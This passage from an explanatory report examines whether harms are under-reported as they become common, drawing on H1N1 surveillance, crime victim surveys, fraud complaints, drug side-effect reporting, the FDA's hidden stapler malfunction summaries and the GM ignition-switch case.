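The new H1N1 virus, or "swine flu", had reached 137 countries and territories by 7 July, with over 98,000 laboratory-confirmed cases. In WHO's *Transcript of virtual press conference with Dr Keiji Fukuda* (2009), Fukuda, a senior WHO official, said that countries with cases should begin to move away from testing everyone because laboratories could not keep up. Some places had already done so. In the Australian state of Victoria, investigating every suspected case had become unsustainable by early June, according to *The Spread of Influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 in Victorian School Children in 2009*.

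On 16 July, WHO stopped publishing its global tables of confirmed cases and no longer required countries where the virus was spreading widely to report each case. WHO's *Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 briefing note 3 (revised)* (2009) gives two reasons besides the workload. First, most patients recovered within a week without treatment, and officials no longer needed individual counts to judge the risk or choose a response. Second, testing mild cases was using up most of some countries' laboratory and response capacity, leaving little for investigating severe ones.

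Where Lyme disease is common, a new case rarely changes what health officials do, so the hours spent investigating it may be better spent on prevention. Case counts are still useful for following trends and would help show whether a future vaccine worked, but only if they are comparable from year to year.

WHO replaced the full count with several kinds of monitoring:

- Countries with widespread transmission would use their existing indicators for seasonal influenza, such as the number of people with flu-like illness or pneumonia.
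- All countries would watch for unusual events, including clusters of severe cases, surges in emergency visits and sudden rises in absence from school or work.
- Even countries with little laboratory capacity would test at least ten samples a week, to confirm that the pandemic virus was causing the illness and to detect changes in it.
- Newly affected countries would still report their first confirmed cases and, where feasible, weekly totals.

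This plan was possible partly because many countries already monitored seasonal influenza. In August, WHO's *Description of the situation* (2009) acknowledged that reported cases understated the real number because countries no longer had to test and report each one.

But by October, the American government was finding it harder to tell which groups the virus was affecting most without individual counts, according to a summary of an Associated Press report by KFF, a health-policy organisation. The CDC was relying on data from states, some of which reported confirmed cases while others reported any illness that might be influenza.

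France stopped testing every suspected case of A/H1N1 influenza on 7 July and turned to sentinel networks, which estimate national totals from what they observe in part of the population. The estimates then ranged from 28,000 cases a week from one network to 130,000 from another, according to *Point of Care Strategy for Rapid Diagnosis of Novel A/H1N1 Influenza Virus*. The gap was too wide for anyone to be confident how many people were ill. Each network could still have shown whether influenza was rising or falling if it detected a steady share of cases.

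## Crime and fraud: police records against surveys of victims

Criminologists can measure the reporting probability directly by asking a random sample of people which crimes they have suffered and which of those the police heard about. The American and British governments have run such surveys for decades, so crime is one of the few subjects on which researchers can check whether people report a smaller share of a harm as it becomes more common.

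### How a survey finds unreported crime

Criminologists call the crimes missing from official records the "dark figure". The sociologists Albert Biderman and Albert Reiss wrote the classic article on it in 1967, when the first American victim surveys were showing far more crime than the police had recorded.

Today's National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) starts with a random sample of American addresses. An interviewer lists the people living at each one, asks everyone aged 12 or over a set of screening questions about the previous six months, and fills in a detailed report on each crime they describe. The report covers whether the police learned of the crime and why the victim did or did not tell them. The reporting probability is the share of crimes described in the survey that the police learned of.

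The latest American rates come from Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, and cover a sample of 109,341 people in 69,396 households.

| Offence | Estimated number, 2024 | Share reported to police |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 841,000 | 75% |
| Robbery | 642,000 | 73% |
| Aggravated assault (with a weapon or serious injury) | 1,342,000 | 69% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 1,610,000 | 41% |
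| Simple assault | 4,127,000 | 40% |
| Other theft | 10,619,000 | 25% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 561,000 | 24% |

Police records therefore give a distorted picture of which crimes are common. Other thefts outnumber vehicle thefts by almost 13 to 1 in the survey, but by only about 4 to 1 among crimes reported to the police.

The table does not show that people stopped reporting offences because they were common. The two most common offences have low reporting rates, but most thefts are minor, and victims may have reported only a quarter of them even when there were far fewer. Rape and sexual assault are the least common offences and also the least reported.

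Tapp and Coen list several reasons why victims don't report crimes. Some fear reprisals or don't want to get the offender into trouble. Others think the police could not or would not help, or consider the crime a private matter or too trivial to report. Rising crime could plausibly strengthen two of these reasons. Overworked police may help less, and someone whose neighbours have all had bicycles stolen may think another theft is too trivial to report.

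Reporting rates for a single year can be unreliable. The share of robberies reported apparently rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 73 per cent in 2024, while the share of rapes and sexual assaults reported fell from 46 to 24 per cent. Victims are unlikely to have changed their behaviour that much in a year. The survey found only about two robberies per 1,000 people, and the 2024 figures use half the usual sample because the other half tested a new questionnaire.

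### Fraud: a common crime that few victims report

Fraud is very common, the losses are often small, and some victims never notice it. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used surveys that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. In about 45 per cent of cases, the victim had complained to someone other than family and friends. But most of those complaints went to a business:

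- 30 per cent of victims complained to the seller or manufacturer.
- About 12 per cent complained to a bank, card company or other payment provider.
- Just over 2 per cent complained to a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles complaints about companies.
- Less than 3 per cent complained to any government body, and more than half of these went to the local police or a local consumer agency.

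Only 4.8 per cent of victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, so a national database of these complaints would miss at least 19 frauds in 20.

People complained most when they could point to a clear loss. Of those billed for something they had never agreed to buy, 61 per cent complained to someone, as did 58 per cent of those who paid for something that never arrived. Less than 20 per cent of those who bought fraudulent credit card insurance or computer repairs complained. The share of victims who complained to the government or a Better Business Bureau ranged from about 20 per cent for debt-relief frauds to less than 1 per cent for fraudulent weight-loss products. Official complaints would therefore make debt-relief fraud look far more common, relative to weight-loss fraud, than it is.

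A seller or bank may return a fraud victim's money, but a government agency often can't. Grosz and Raval, two FTC economists, suggest that victims may gain little from complaining to an agency, even though their complaints help it catch offenders and warn other people.

In England and Wales, interviewers for a similar survey ask people aged 16 and over about crimes in the past 12 months. ONS, the UK's national statistics office, used the survey for the year to June 2026 to estimate that there were 4.5 million frauds, out of 9.7 million crimes in its headline total. The national reporting service, Report Fraud, recorded 348,944 frauds that victims had reported directly, or about one for every 13 in the survey estimate.

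That ratio is only a rough guide to the reporting probability, because direct reports can come from businesses, which the survey leaves out, and some reports never become recorded offences. *Fraud Incidents in England and Wales Surge 31% to 4.2 Million*, a news summary, gives the reported share as one in eight, based on survey answers from the year to March 2025.

A more detailed ONS bulletin on the same year helps explain why so few people report fraud. Victims lost money in about 3 million of that year's 4.2 million frauds. In 70 per cent of those cases the loss was under £250, and in 70 per cent the victim got all the money back. Victims said they were not affected at all in 40 per cent of all frauds, and mentioned shame, embarrassment or self-blame in 13 per cent. These reasons would discourage people from reporting whether fraud was rising or falling.

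### Fraud up, reports down

In one year of the British figures, survey estimates and reports moved in opposite directions. The table compares changes in the survey estimates with changes in direct reports, for both fraud and computer misuse, which covers hacking and viruses. The last column divides the change in reports by the change in the survey estimate to show how the number of reports per surveyed incident changed.

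| Crime and period | Survey estimate | Direct reports | Reports per surveyed incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, year to March 2025 | +31% | −4% | −27% |
| Computer misuse, year to March 2025 | −32% | +36% | +100% |
| Fraud, year to June 2026 | +11% | +15% | +4% |
| Computer misuse, year to June 2026 | +23% | +9% | −11% |

Fraud rose in the survey but fell in police data, which Crest Advisory, a British consultancy, took as a sign that people were reporting less of it. The figures in the first row imply a reporting elasticity of about 1.15, just above one, the level beyond which reports fall as incidents rise. In three of the four rows, reports per incident moved in the opposite direction to the crime, as one would expect if people report a crime less when it becomes more common.

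However, errors in the survey would produce the same pattern. If ONS happens to interview an unusually high number of fraud victims one year, its estimate will be too high and reports per incident will seem to fall, even if victims are just as likely to report as before. The 31 per cent rise also started from a fairly low estimate of 3.2 million, compared with 3.4 million in the year to March 2017.

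The two sources also cover different periods. People interviewed between April 2024 and March 2025 described crimes going back to April 2023, whereas the direct reports are for a single year. When Report Fraud replaced an older service, Action Fraud, in December 2025, improvements to the system increased the number of reports. ONS left recorded fraud out of its bulletin for the year to December 2025 but continued to publish the survey estimates. The last two rows of the table are therefore weak evidence about victims' willingness to report.

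There is little sign of a shift towards less serious kinds of fraud, which could also have reduced reporting. Bank and credit account fraud, whose victims are most likely to get their money back, made up a little under 60 per cent of the survey total in both years.

Victims may also have lost faith in the police. LBC, a British news station, reported that 51 per cent of crime victims in the year to March 2025 were satisfied with how the police handled their case, down from 55 per cent a year earlier and 75 per cent in 2013/14. If rising fraud had overwhelmed investigators, victims might have become less likely to report it because they expected a poor response. But satisfaction had been trending downward for a decade, including in years when crime overall was falling.

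### Do people report less where there is more crime?

Comparisons between places provide another test. Levitt (1998), in *The Relationship Between Crime Reporting and Police*, used victim surveys from 26 large American cities between 1971 and 1975, with about 10,000 household interviews in each. Levitt mainly wanted to know whether hiring more police made victims more likely to report crimes, which would hide some of the resulting fall in crime. But the calculation also included how common each crime was:

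log(reporting rate) = *b* × log(police per resident) + *c* × log(crimes per resident) + effects of victims' age, sex and race

The crime rate here comes from the survey, so it includes unreported crimes. The coefficient *c* is the percentage change in the reporting rate when crime is one per cent higher, and −*c* estimates the reporting elasticity.

| Offence | Reporting elasticity | Standard error |
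|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Personal theft | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Simple assault | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Aggravated assault | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Motor vehicle theft | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Burglary | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Household theft | −0.12 | 0.07 |

Victims in cities with more crime reported a smaller share of it for five of the seven offences, but only the robbery result is clearly different from zero, and that effect is modest. The city with the most robberies had 3.2 times as many per resident as the city with the fewest. An elasticity of 0.19 implies a reporting rate about 20 per cent lower there, so the police would still hear of 2.6 times as many robberies per resident. If a harm with the same elasticity grew tenfold, its recorded count would rise to about 6.5 times its original level.

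These cities differed in many ways besides crime, and the calculation accounts for only a few of them. The survey could also have created some of the pattern. If interviewers in some cities were better at getting victims to mention minor incidents they had not reported to the police, those cities would seem to have both more crime and less reporting. A threefold difference between cities is also small compared with the growth of a new kind of harm, so the results can't rule out a stronger effect at much higher levels.

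Levitt estimated that 10 per cent more officers per resident was associated with a 1.1 per cent higher reporting rate for robbery. The estimates for most other offences were also positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Across three kinds of analysis, each additional officer led to reports of about five serious crimes that would otherwise have gone unreported. One of the three compared other recorded crimes with murders, because the police learn of nearly all murders. If a city hires more officers and its recorded robberies rise relative to its murders, people may be reporting, or the police recording, a larger share of robberies. So a city that responds to rising crime by hiring police may offset some of the fall in reporting.

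Levitt also checked whether victims are more likely to report a crime when the offender is more likely to be caught. Adding arrest rates to the comparison of cities barely changed the results, and the effects of arrest rates were small, some positive and some negative. This is some evidence against the idea that victims stop reporting when the police solve fewer cases.

In American surveys from 1973 to 1991, crime victims in cities of over 250,000 people were less likely to go to the police than victims in smaller places. Levitt's estimates imply that if victims reported 50 per cent of a type of crime in a small city, they would report about 45 per cent of it in a large one. Large cities often have more crime, but also more anonymity and different relations with the police.

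Baumer (2002), in *Neighborhood Disadvantage and Police Notification by Victims of Violence*, looked for differences on a smaller scale by linking national survey answers to census data on neighbourhoods. Neighbourhood disadvantage had no apparent effect on whether victims of robbery and serious assault notified the police, although there were good reasons to expect less reporting in poor areas, including joblessness and distrust of institutions. This result counts against a large effect of familiarity with crime but does not test it directly, because disadvantage is only a stand-in for crime levels.

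Raval's *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior* compares fraud complaints with lists of victims from four FTC cases. There were thousands of victims or more for every few complaints. Still, complaint rates were 13 to 17 per cent higher in areas where victimisation was one standard deviation higher.

This result could still be consistent with prevalence-driven under-reporting, because the complaint rate may mean complaints per resident. If so, in an area with 30 per cent more victims and 15 per cent more complaints than another, a smaller share of victims would have complained. The result does suggest that familiarity with fraud did not reduce reporting enough to make complaints fall where fraud was most common.

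Trends over time also offer little support for a strong effect. Anderson found that the share of fraud victims who complained to anyone outside their family and friends was about the same in 2005, 2011 and 2017. This makes a steady loss of interest in fraud unlikely, although three surveys could miss changes between those years.

### More recorded violence, less violence in the survey

Changes in how the police record crime can affect the number of recorded crimes much more than any of these differences in reporting. In January 2014, the UK's statistics regulator withdrew its accreditation from police crime figures because of evidence that they might be unreliable. Police forces then improved their recording, and LBC reported that the total for England and Wales rose from 4.2 million in 2014/15 to 6.1 million in 2019/20. According to LBC, the ONS attributed the growth over the decade largely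 to better recording.

The contrast is clearest for violence. Police-recorded violence has risen a great deal since 2015, which ONS attributes mainly to better recording. In the victim survey, violence fell by 36 per cent, from 1.5 million incidents in the year to March 2016 to 939,000 in the year to June 2026.

Clarifying one rule had a similar effect on recorded robbery. In April 2025, the government told police forces that a thief who uses or threatens violence against anyone in a shop has committed robbery of business property. Recorded robberies of businesses then rose by 67 per cent to 31,089 in the year to June 2026. Total recorded robbery rose by 10 per cent, even though robbery of personal property fell by 7 per cent.

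The records can also grow because an organisation shares more of what it already knows. Fraud reports from UK Finance, a banking industry body, rose by 79 per cent to around 1 million in the same year, mainly because the reporting service had worked more closely with UK Finance's members.

ONS still prefers police figures for homicide, robbery and crimes involving weapons. These crimes are rare enough that a survey finds few victims, and serious enough that the police hear about many of them. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* adds that fraud records cover businesses, which a household survey leaves out. A survey is better for common crimes, because the sample contains enough victims to follow a trend and police records omit most cases.

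### What victims cannot tell an interviewer

Surveys also miss some crimes. The police in England and Wales recorded about 1.34 million violent offences in the year to June 2026, more than the 939,000 estimated from the survey. Police figures include attacks on children under 16 and people living in institutions, whom the survey excludes. The Office for National Statistics also warns that victims of domestic violence may not tell an interviewer about it.

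The questions in a survey affect how many crimes people remember or mention. In 2024, the American government gave half its sample the old questionnaire and the other half a new one. *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (Asher, 2026) reports that the new questions found much more crime, and that the gap was generally larger for crimes that often go unreported to the police. The new estimates were 62 per cent higher for rape and sexual assault and 31 per cent higher for other theft, but hardly different for robbery and aggravated assault. Vehicle theft was an exception, because its estimate was 42 per cent higher even though victims report most of it.

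If people tend to forget minor incidents, they may forget more of them as the incidents become routine. The survey would then understate growth for the same reason as the police records. Interviewers can prompt people's memories, but they have no outside list of minor thefts to check the answers against.

The American survey can also undercount repeated crimes. When a victim can't describe each of many similar crimes separately, the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the survey, counts no more than ten. The cap stops a few extreme answers from distorting the national estimate, and such series of crimes made up only 1.5 per cent of the 2023 total. But a cap like this would hide much of the growth in a harm that people encounter every day.

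Fraud victims may not know they were deceived. Someone who buys a useless weight-loss pill may blame their own lack of willpower and so report nothing to the police or a survey interviewer. Others know about the fraud but not how it worked. Sims reports in a security trade magazine that British fraud reports in which victims identified AI as a factor rose from 193 in 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26. Victims can name AI only if they notice or suspect it, so the rise could reflect greater awareness as well as more fraud. Surveys of deepfake and voice-clone victims also depend on people noticing or suspecting AI.

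Many people also refuse to take part. The response rate in England and Wales was 48 per cent in the year to March 2026, although ONS found that falling response had little effect on the reliability of its crime estimates. In the United States, 53 per cent of eligible households completed interviews in 2025 (Truman and Tapp, 2026, *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*). A lapse in government funding also stopped interviews that October and November, so statisticians gave more weight to interviews from the surrounding months.

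The results are also slow to appear. Truman and Tapp published preliminary estimates in October 2026, but these did not include reporting rates, and the final estimates are due in 2027. Because the questionnaire changed, the new estimates are not directly comparable with the old series, which ended in 2024. A two-year wait matters little for burglary, but a harm that doubled every year would be four times as common by the time the figures came out.

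## Medicines, medical devices and cars: what happens to reports of known faults

Drug regulators rely mostly on doctors, patients and manufacturers to report suspected side effects, and have no equivalent of a victim survey. Researchers have long believed that reports about a new drug are frequent at first, peak about two years after its launch, and then decline, a pattern called the Weber effect. If the effect were general, it would be a well-documented case of people losing interest in reporting a familiar harm.

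### What Weber found

In 1984, J. C. P. Weber analysed British reports on seven anti-inflammatory painkillers and found that they peaked around the end of the second year and then declined. Weber put the decline down to mild and trivial reactions. Doctors went on reporting serious ones, such as perforated ulcers, "in a quite constant manner", according to a passage quoted in *The Weber Effect and the United States Food and Drug Administration* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014). Hoffman and colleagues add that people who cite the Weber effect often leave this part out. If serious reports do hold steady, a count of serious harms could stay usable while a count of minor ones becomes less reliable.

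Weber's doctors may also have been following instructions. Britain's "Black Triangle" scheme required prescribers to pay special attention to side effects during a drug's first two years, so reports peaked around the end of that period.

Japan has a shorter version of the same arrangement. For the first six months after a launch, company representatives regularly visit hospitals and clinics to collect reports of side effects. Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues (2015), in *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*, examined five drugs from Chugai, the manufacturer they worked for. Reports on three of the five peaked within those six months. The study had no comparison drug without such visits, but the early peaks suggest that the number of reports depends partly on how long somebody keeps asking for them.

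### Sixty-two American drugs

Hoffman and colleagues looked for the Weber effect in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They chose 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010, each with at least 1,000 reports naming it as the main suspect, and followed them for up to four years. There were 334,984 reports in all. On average, the number of reports per quarter rose for the first three to seven quarters and then levelled off.

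Hoffman and colleagues had enough data on 42 of the drugs to check whether reports declined after the second year. Reports fell significantly for six drugs, rose significantly for 14 and showed no clear trend for the other 22. The researchers concluded that worries about the Weber effect in modern American data were unfounded. Four of the five researchers worked for AdverseEvents, a company that sold analyses of such data, so they had a commercial interest in the data's reliability.

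Hoffman and colleagues' results count against a general fall in the number of reports. They are much weaker evidence about the reporting probability, because the researchers had no figures on how many people took each drug. New drugs often gain patients for several years. If the number of patients doubled while reports stayed level, and the drug was no safer, the reporting elasticity would be one.

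Arora, Jalali and Vohora (2017), in *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs*, studied 15 drugs, nearly all of them cancer treatments. None had the classic pattern, in which reports peak in the second year and then decline continuously. To try to account for how much the drugs were used, they also estimated the number of reports per thousand units sold for seven of them. This rate fell in the second year for five of the seven. Reports on one of those five, pemetrexed, rose in the second year, but reports per unit sold fell that year and kept falling for the rest of the five-year period.

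Arora and colleagues took this as further evidence against the Weber effect, since reports per unit did not peak in the second year and then decline. But if people were losing interest, we would expect reports per unit to fall whether or not they peaked first. A general decline in reporting is unlikely to explain the fall, because total reports to the FDA more than doubled between 2006 and 2010.

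The evidence is mixed. Pemetrexed was the only one of the seven drugs whose rate fell throughout, and panitumumab's rose for three years after its second-year dip. The sales figures are rough because Arora and colleagues divided each drug's American revenue by a price published by a Canadian regulator. Earlier studies disagreed about whether the Weber effect occurred even with the kind of painkiller Weber had studied. One found it in American reports, but another, which divided reports by prescriptions, did not.

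### Do doctors stop reporting common reactions?

The Weber effect concerns the age of a drug. Matsuda and colleagues also tested whether doctors become less likely to report the reactions that occur most often, which is closer to prevalence-driven under-reporting.

They took 5,967 reactions from the five drugs' first two years on the market and sorted them using each drug's official package insert. Reactions in the insert's highest frequency category counted as common and all others as uncommon. They then tracked the ratio of common to uncommon reactions in the reports. Both kinds of reaction come from the same drug, so growth in its use should not change the ratio.

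The ratio fell steadily for two of the five drugs, peginterferon alfa-2a and sevelamer. The changes were small, and few of the reported reactions were in the common group. Doctors may also have learned to prevent the common reactions, which would lower the ratio without any change in reporting.

A second result was more consistent. For all five drugs, serious reactions made up a larger share of reports after the first six months than during them, which fits Weber's explanation. But the company's visits had also ended by then. Doctors may never have been keen to report minor reactions, and may have mentioned them only because a representative asked.

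### Less use, safer use or less interest

A fall in reports can also mean that fewer people are taking the drug. Belančić, Mas and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Safety Signals*, studied three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, a rare inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. They counted the suspected side effects reported each year up to 2024 in EudraVigilance, the European Union's database, and used software to look for points where the trend changed.

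| Drug | How patients take it | EU approval | First trend in reports, per year | Later trend, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nusinersen | repeated injections into the spinal fluid | 2017 | +105% | −16% |
| Onasemnogene abeparvovec | a single infusion of gene therapy | 2020 | +657% | +18%, not significant |
| Risdiplam | daily, by mouth | 2021 | +216% | no change of trend |

Only nusinersen shows the Weber effect. Its reports peaked in 2019–2020, two to three years after approval, but the first competing treatment also arrived in 2020. Belančić and colleagues suggest that patients switched to the newer drugs, which would reduce reports on nusinersen even if everyone remained just as willing to report. They also describe the decline as a sign of a stabilising safety profile. They could not confirm either explanation because they had no data on the number of patients. The other two drugs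 had been on sale for only three or four full years, so their reports could still decline.

Drugs can also become safer as doctors learn how to use them. Researchers at Eisai, a Japanese drug company, looked for this improvement with iguratimod, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. As a condition of approval, the company had to register every patient who started the drug between September 2012 and April 2013 and collect safety reports from their doctors for a year. Because this surveillance covered every patient, it depended much less on doctors deciding that a reaction was worth reporting.

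Shibata, Yoshimura and colleagues (2021) credit two sets of warnings with reducing adverse reactions among 2,666 patients taking the drug iguratimod, in *Effectiveness of drug safety measures for reducing the incidence of adverse drug reactions*. The first, in December 2012, advised caution in combining iguratimod with the blood thinner warfarin, and the rate of reactions afterwards was 27% lower than before. In May 2013, the company and the regulator told doctors not to combine the drugs at all and to watch for liver problems. Compared with the period just before, the rate of reactions then fell by 28% and the rate of liver problems by 53%.

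There are reasons to doubt that the warnings caused most of the drop in reactions. Only 40 patients took iguratimod with warfarin, so preventing that combination could not by itself have cut reactions among all patients by a quarter. Reactions were also most common around the eighth week of treatment, and after registration closed to new patients in April 2013, those already in the study moved past their riskiest weeks. The estimated rate had already dropped from 0.10 reactions per patient a month in February–March to 0.07 in April–May, before the second set of warnings.

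But whatever the cause, the decline in recorded reactions was probably mostly real. In a voluntary database, it could easily have been mistaken for waning interest in reporting. People might make the same mistake with any product that causes most of its problems when people first start using it.

### A label for any curve that rises and falls

Some researchers now use Weber's name for almost any peak in reports. In *Computational pharmacovigilance of tranexamic acid* (2026), Wu, Shen and colleagues examined 1,577 reports to the FDA about a drug that reduces bleeding. The number of reports per year was stable from 2004 to 2009, grew until 2018, peaked in 2019 and then declined until 2023. They call this a "typical Weber effect pattern".

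Doctors have used tranexamic acid since the 1960s, so the peak came about half a century too late to fit Weber's description. Wu and colleagues provide a better explanation for the rise. A large trial in 2010 showed that the drug reduced deaths from bleeding, the World Health Organization listed it as an essential treatment, and European guidelines recommended it for major surgery in 2013. Presumably, more patients then took it and more had side effects.

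The decline after 2019 is harder to explain. Doctors may have become used to the drug's side effects, but the pandemic may also have changed how often they used it or what they reported. The data for 2023 cover only three quarters of the year. Calling the curve a Weber effect suggests that the cause has already been established.

### Publicity brings reports back

Publicity can make people more likely to report a side effect, which drug-safety researchers call the notoriety effect. Reports on similar drugs may rise too, and *Characterization of Antineoplastic Agents Inducing Taste and Smell Disorders Using the FAERS Database* calls this the ripple effect. Sevelamer, one of the drugs in the Japanese study, may be an example of the notoriety effect. Its manufacturer added intestinal perforation to the warnings on the package insert four months after launch, and Matsuda and colleagues think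 this could have increased reports in those early months.

Official alerts can also increase reporting. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues list drugs for which reports of a particular reaction seemed to rise sharply in connection with an FDA alert about it. Most of the reactions concerned the heart or blood vessels, but the list also includes suicidal behaviour and hostility. An alert can follow a real increase in harm, so not every such rise is due to publicity.

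The notoriety effect also makes declines harder to interpret. If a warning causes a burst of reports and reporting then returns to normal, the curve will look much like Weber's, even though people are no less willing to report the reaction than before the warning.

A German study of medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions of ADHD medications*, describes several such changes in a single series. Published warnings may have raised reports on two of the drugs in 2013. Reports on the medicines as a group grew between 2017 and 2018, probably because new European rules required companies to forward reports of non-serious reactions. They fell between 2021 and 2022, perhaps because side effects of COVID-19 vaccines had become common and people were busy reporting those instead.

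### The FDA's separate file for familiar faults

Medical device makers in the United States must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. The agency publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE, which doctors and researchers search for signs of trouble. From 1997 to 2019, however, the FDA let some makers report familiar problems another way.

Under alternative summary reporting, a company could ask for an exemption covering specific, well-understood problems with a particular device. It then sent the FDA a spreadsheet, usually every quarter, instead of describing each case, and the cases did not appear individually in MAUDE. The exemption could not cover deaths.

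The programme began because there were too many reports. Larry Kessler, the former FDA official who proposed it, described its origins in KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, the March 2019 investigation that brought it to wide attention. After scandals over unreported device problems, companies faced criminal penalties for failing to report them, and thousands of reports a month began to arrive for about 15 people to review. Many were so alike that Kessler called reading them one by one "mind-numbing". With a spreadsheet, reviewers could look for new problems or a sudden rise in an old one.

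The FDA was still giving much the same reason when it closed the programme. Shuren, who ran the agency's device centre, said in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that summaries had let staff review known problems efficiently and concentrate on new or poorly understood risks. He added that product labels often already described the exempted problems.

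By then, the file held over 6 million events from 1999 to April 2019 according to FDA data pages, or 5.7 million according to *Five things found in the FDA's hidden device database* (Lupkin, 2019). The agency had granted 108 exemptions, and companies were still filing more summary reports each year, from 431,000 in 2014 to 481,000 in 2017.

### Surgical staplers

Surgical staplers are the clearest example of how this affected the public record. A stapler cuts tissue and seals it in one movement. If it cuts a large blood vessel but fails to seal it, the patient can bleed to death within minutes. Kessler told KFF Health News that the number of malfunctions had made staplers an easy choice for the programme, so in this case a harm dropped out of the public count because it was common.

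In the first 28 months of summary reporting, stapler makers reported more than 5,100 malfunctions and injuries, or about 2,200 a year. In 2016, their summaries included nearly 10,000, more than four times the earlier annual rate. Some of the growth may have come from surgeons using staplers more often. The public database, by contrast, received 18 stapler reports in 2011, 84 in 2016 and 79 in 2018.

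After a stapler locked up during an appendix removal, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched the public database and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

However, comparing 84 with nearly 10,000 makes the gap look wider than it was. MAUDE had separate categories for staplers and the staples they fire, and companies could report much the same problem under either. The FDA later combined the two, as KFF Health News described in *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*. From 2011 to 2018, the FDA received nearly 110,000 reports of malfunctions or injuries, more than 56,000 of them in the summaries. The public database therefore held just under half of the reports, rather than one in a hundred.

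The public reports were still a poor guide for anyone choosing a stapler. Medtronic, whose subsidiary Covidien made staplers, used the exemption until July 2017. Ethicon, the other big manufacturer, said it had not used it. A surgeon comparing the two companies' public records would have seen a larger share of Ethicon's malfunctions than of Medtronic's. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, told KFF Health News that sales staff could show doctors a printout of the public reports and leave out the rest.

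The end of the exemption also produced an apparent surge. Medtronic reported about 1,000 staple malfunctions or injuries to the public database in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018. As with Lyme disease in Massachusetts, anyone who didn't know about the rule might have thought the problem had become much worse.

Analysts can use the date and text of a written exemption only if they know it exists, and few people knew about the FDA's exemption programme. The FDA published the list of exempted devices at first, according to Kessler, but by 2019 it declined to provide a complete one. Robert Califf, who led the agency from 2016 to 2017, had never heard of the programme, and neither had the device specialists at ECRI, a non-profit that advises hospitals on dangerous equipment.

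Unlike doctors, the FDA had the full numbers all along. It could have seen stapler malfunctions rising, yet it kept staplers in its lowest risk class, alongside tongue depressors, until after the investigation. Its reviewers may have judged the known risk acceptable, or they may have paid less attention to a problem they thought they already understood, but the public figures don't show which.

### What replaced the summaries

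The FDA acted quickly once the figures were public. In March 2019, it warned doctors about the dangers of staplers. The next month, Shuren's statement on surgical staplers proposed moving them to a higher risk class, citing more than 41,000 individual reports from January 2011 to March 2018, including 366 deaths and over 9,000 serious injuries. All of these reports had reached the agency through the normal route, so even the visible part of the record was alarming once totalled. The final order requires manufacturers to submit staplers for review before selling them. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, links the order to both the FDA's own review and the press investigation.

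In June 2019, the FDA revoked the last exemptions, which 13 manufacturers held for dental implants, implantable defibrillators and pacemaker electrodes. It also released the old summary data.

A newer FDA programme lets makers of more than 5,500 types of device summarise certain malfunctions each quarter instead of reporting each one separately, according to KFF Health News. Companies may not use it for deaths or serious injuries, and the summaries appear in MAUDE. The FDA receives over two million device reports each year, according to its *MDR Data Files*, so it is hard to avoid grouping similar cases in some way.

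A public summary is much better than a hidden one, but it can still mislead someone who counts records. Under a separate exemption for injuries alleged in lawsuits, a maker of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, could attach a spreadsheet of up to 1,175 patients to a single injury report. Eight mesh makers sent the FDA nearly 12,000 injuries this way in 2017. According to FDA guidance on exemptions, MAUDE now has a field for the number of events each report covers. Analysts can get the total by adding up that field, if they know to do so and companies fill it in correctly.

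### The General Motors ignition switch

The FDA granted the stapler exemption on the assumption that it already understood the fault. General Motors (GM) also believed it understood a stalling problem in its cars, but it was mistaken.

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, and the driver lost power steering and airbag protection.

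GM's board hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the company had taken so long to act. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch Recalls* (Valukas, 2014) describes more than a decade of missed chances. Customers complained about stalling, and journalists wrote about it. But GM's engineers thought that a driver could still steer and brake a stalled car, so they classed stalling as a customer convenience problem. They did not realise that the airbags would not inflate.

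That classification meant GM did not treat the fault as urgent. An American carmaker that decides a car has a safety defect must notify the regulator within five working days and recall the car, but it has neither duty for an inconvenience. GM's staff weighed possible repairs against their cost. In 2005, the company sent dealers a bulletin suggesting that customers remove heavy items from their key rings. It did not begin the recall until February 2014. The recall eventually covered about 2.6 million cars, and GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

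The engineers misjudged the severity of stalling early on, and later complaints then looked like more examples of a minor problem. The misjudgment did not result from complaints becoming routine, so this was not prevalence-driven under-reporting. Any rule that requires reports only of serious harm, including the severity thresholds in AI reporting laws, is vulnerable to the same error, because somebody has to judge how serious a harm is before its full consequences are known.

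### Recall fatigue

After the ignition-switch scandal, carmakers recalled about 64 million vehicles in the United States in 2014, roughly twice the previous record. Safety officials sometimes worry that owners who receive too many recall notices will start to ignore them, a problem known as recall fatigue.

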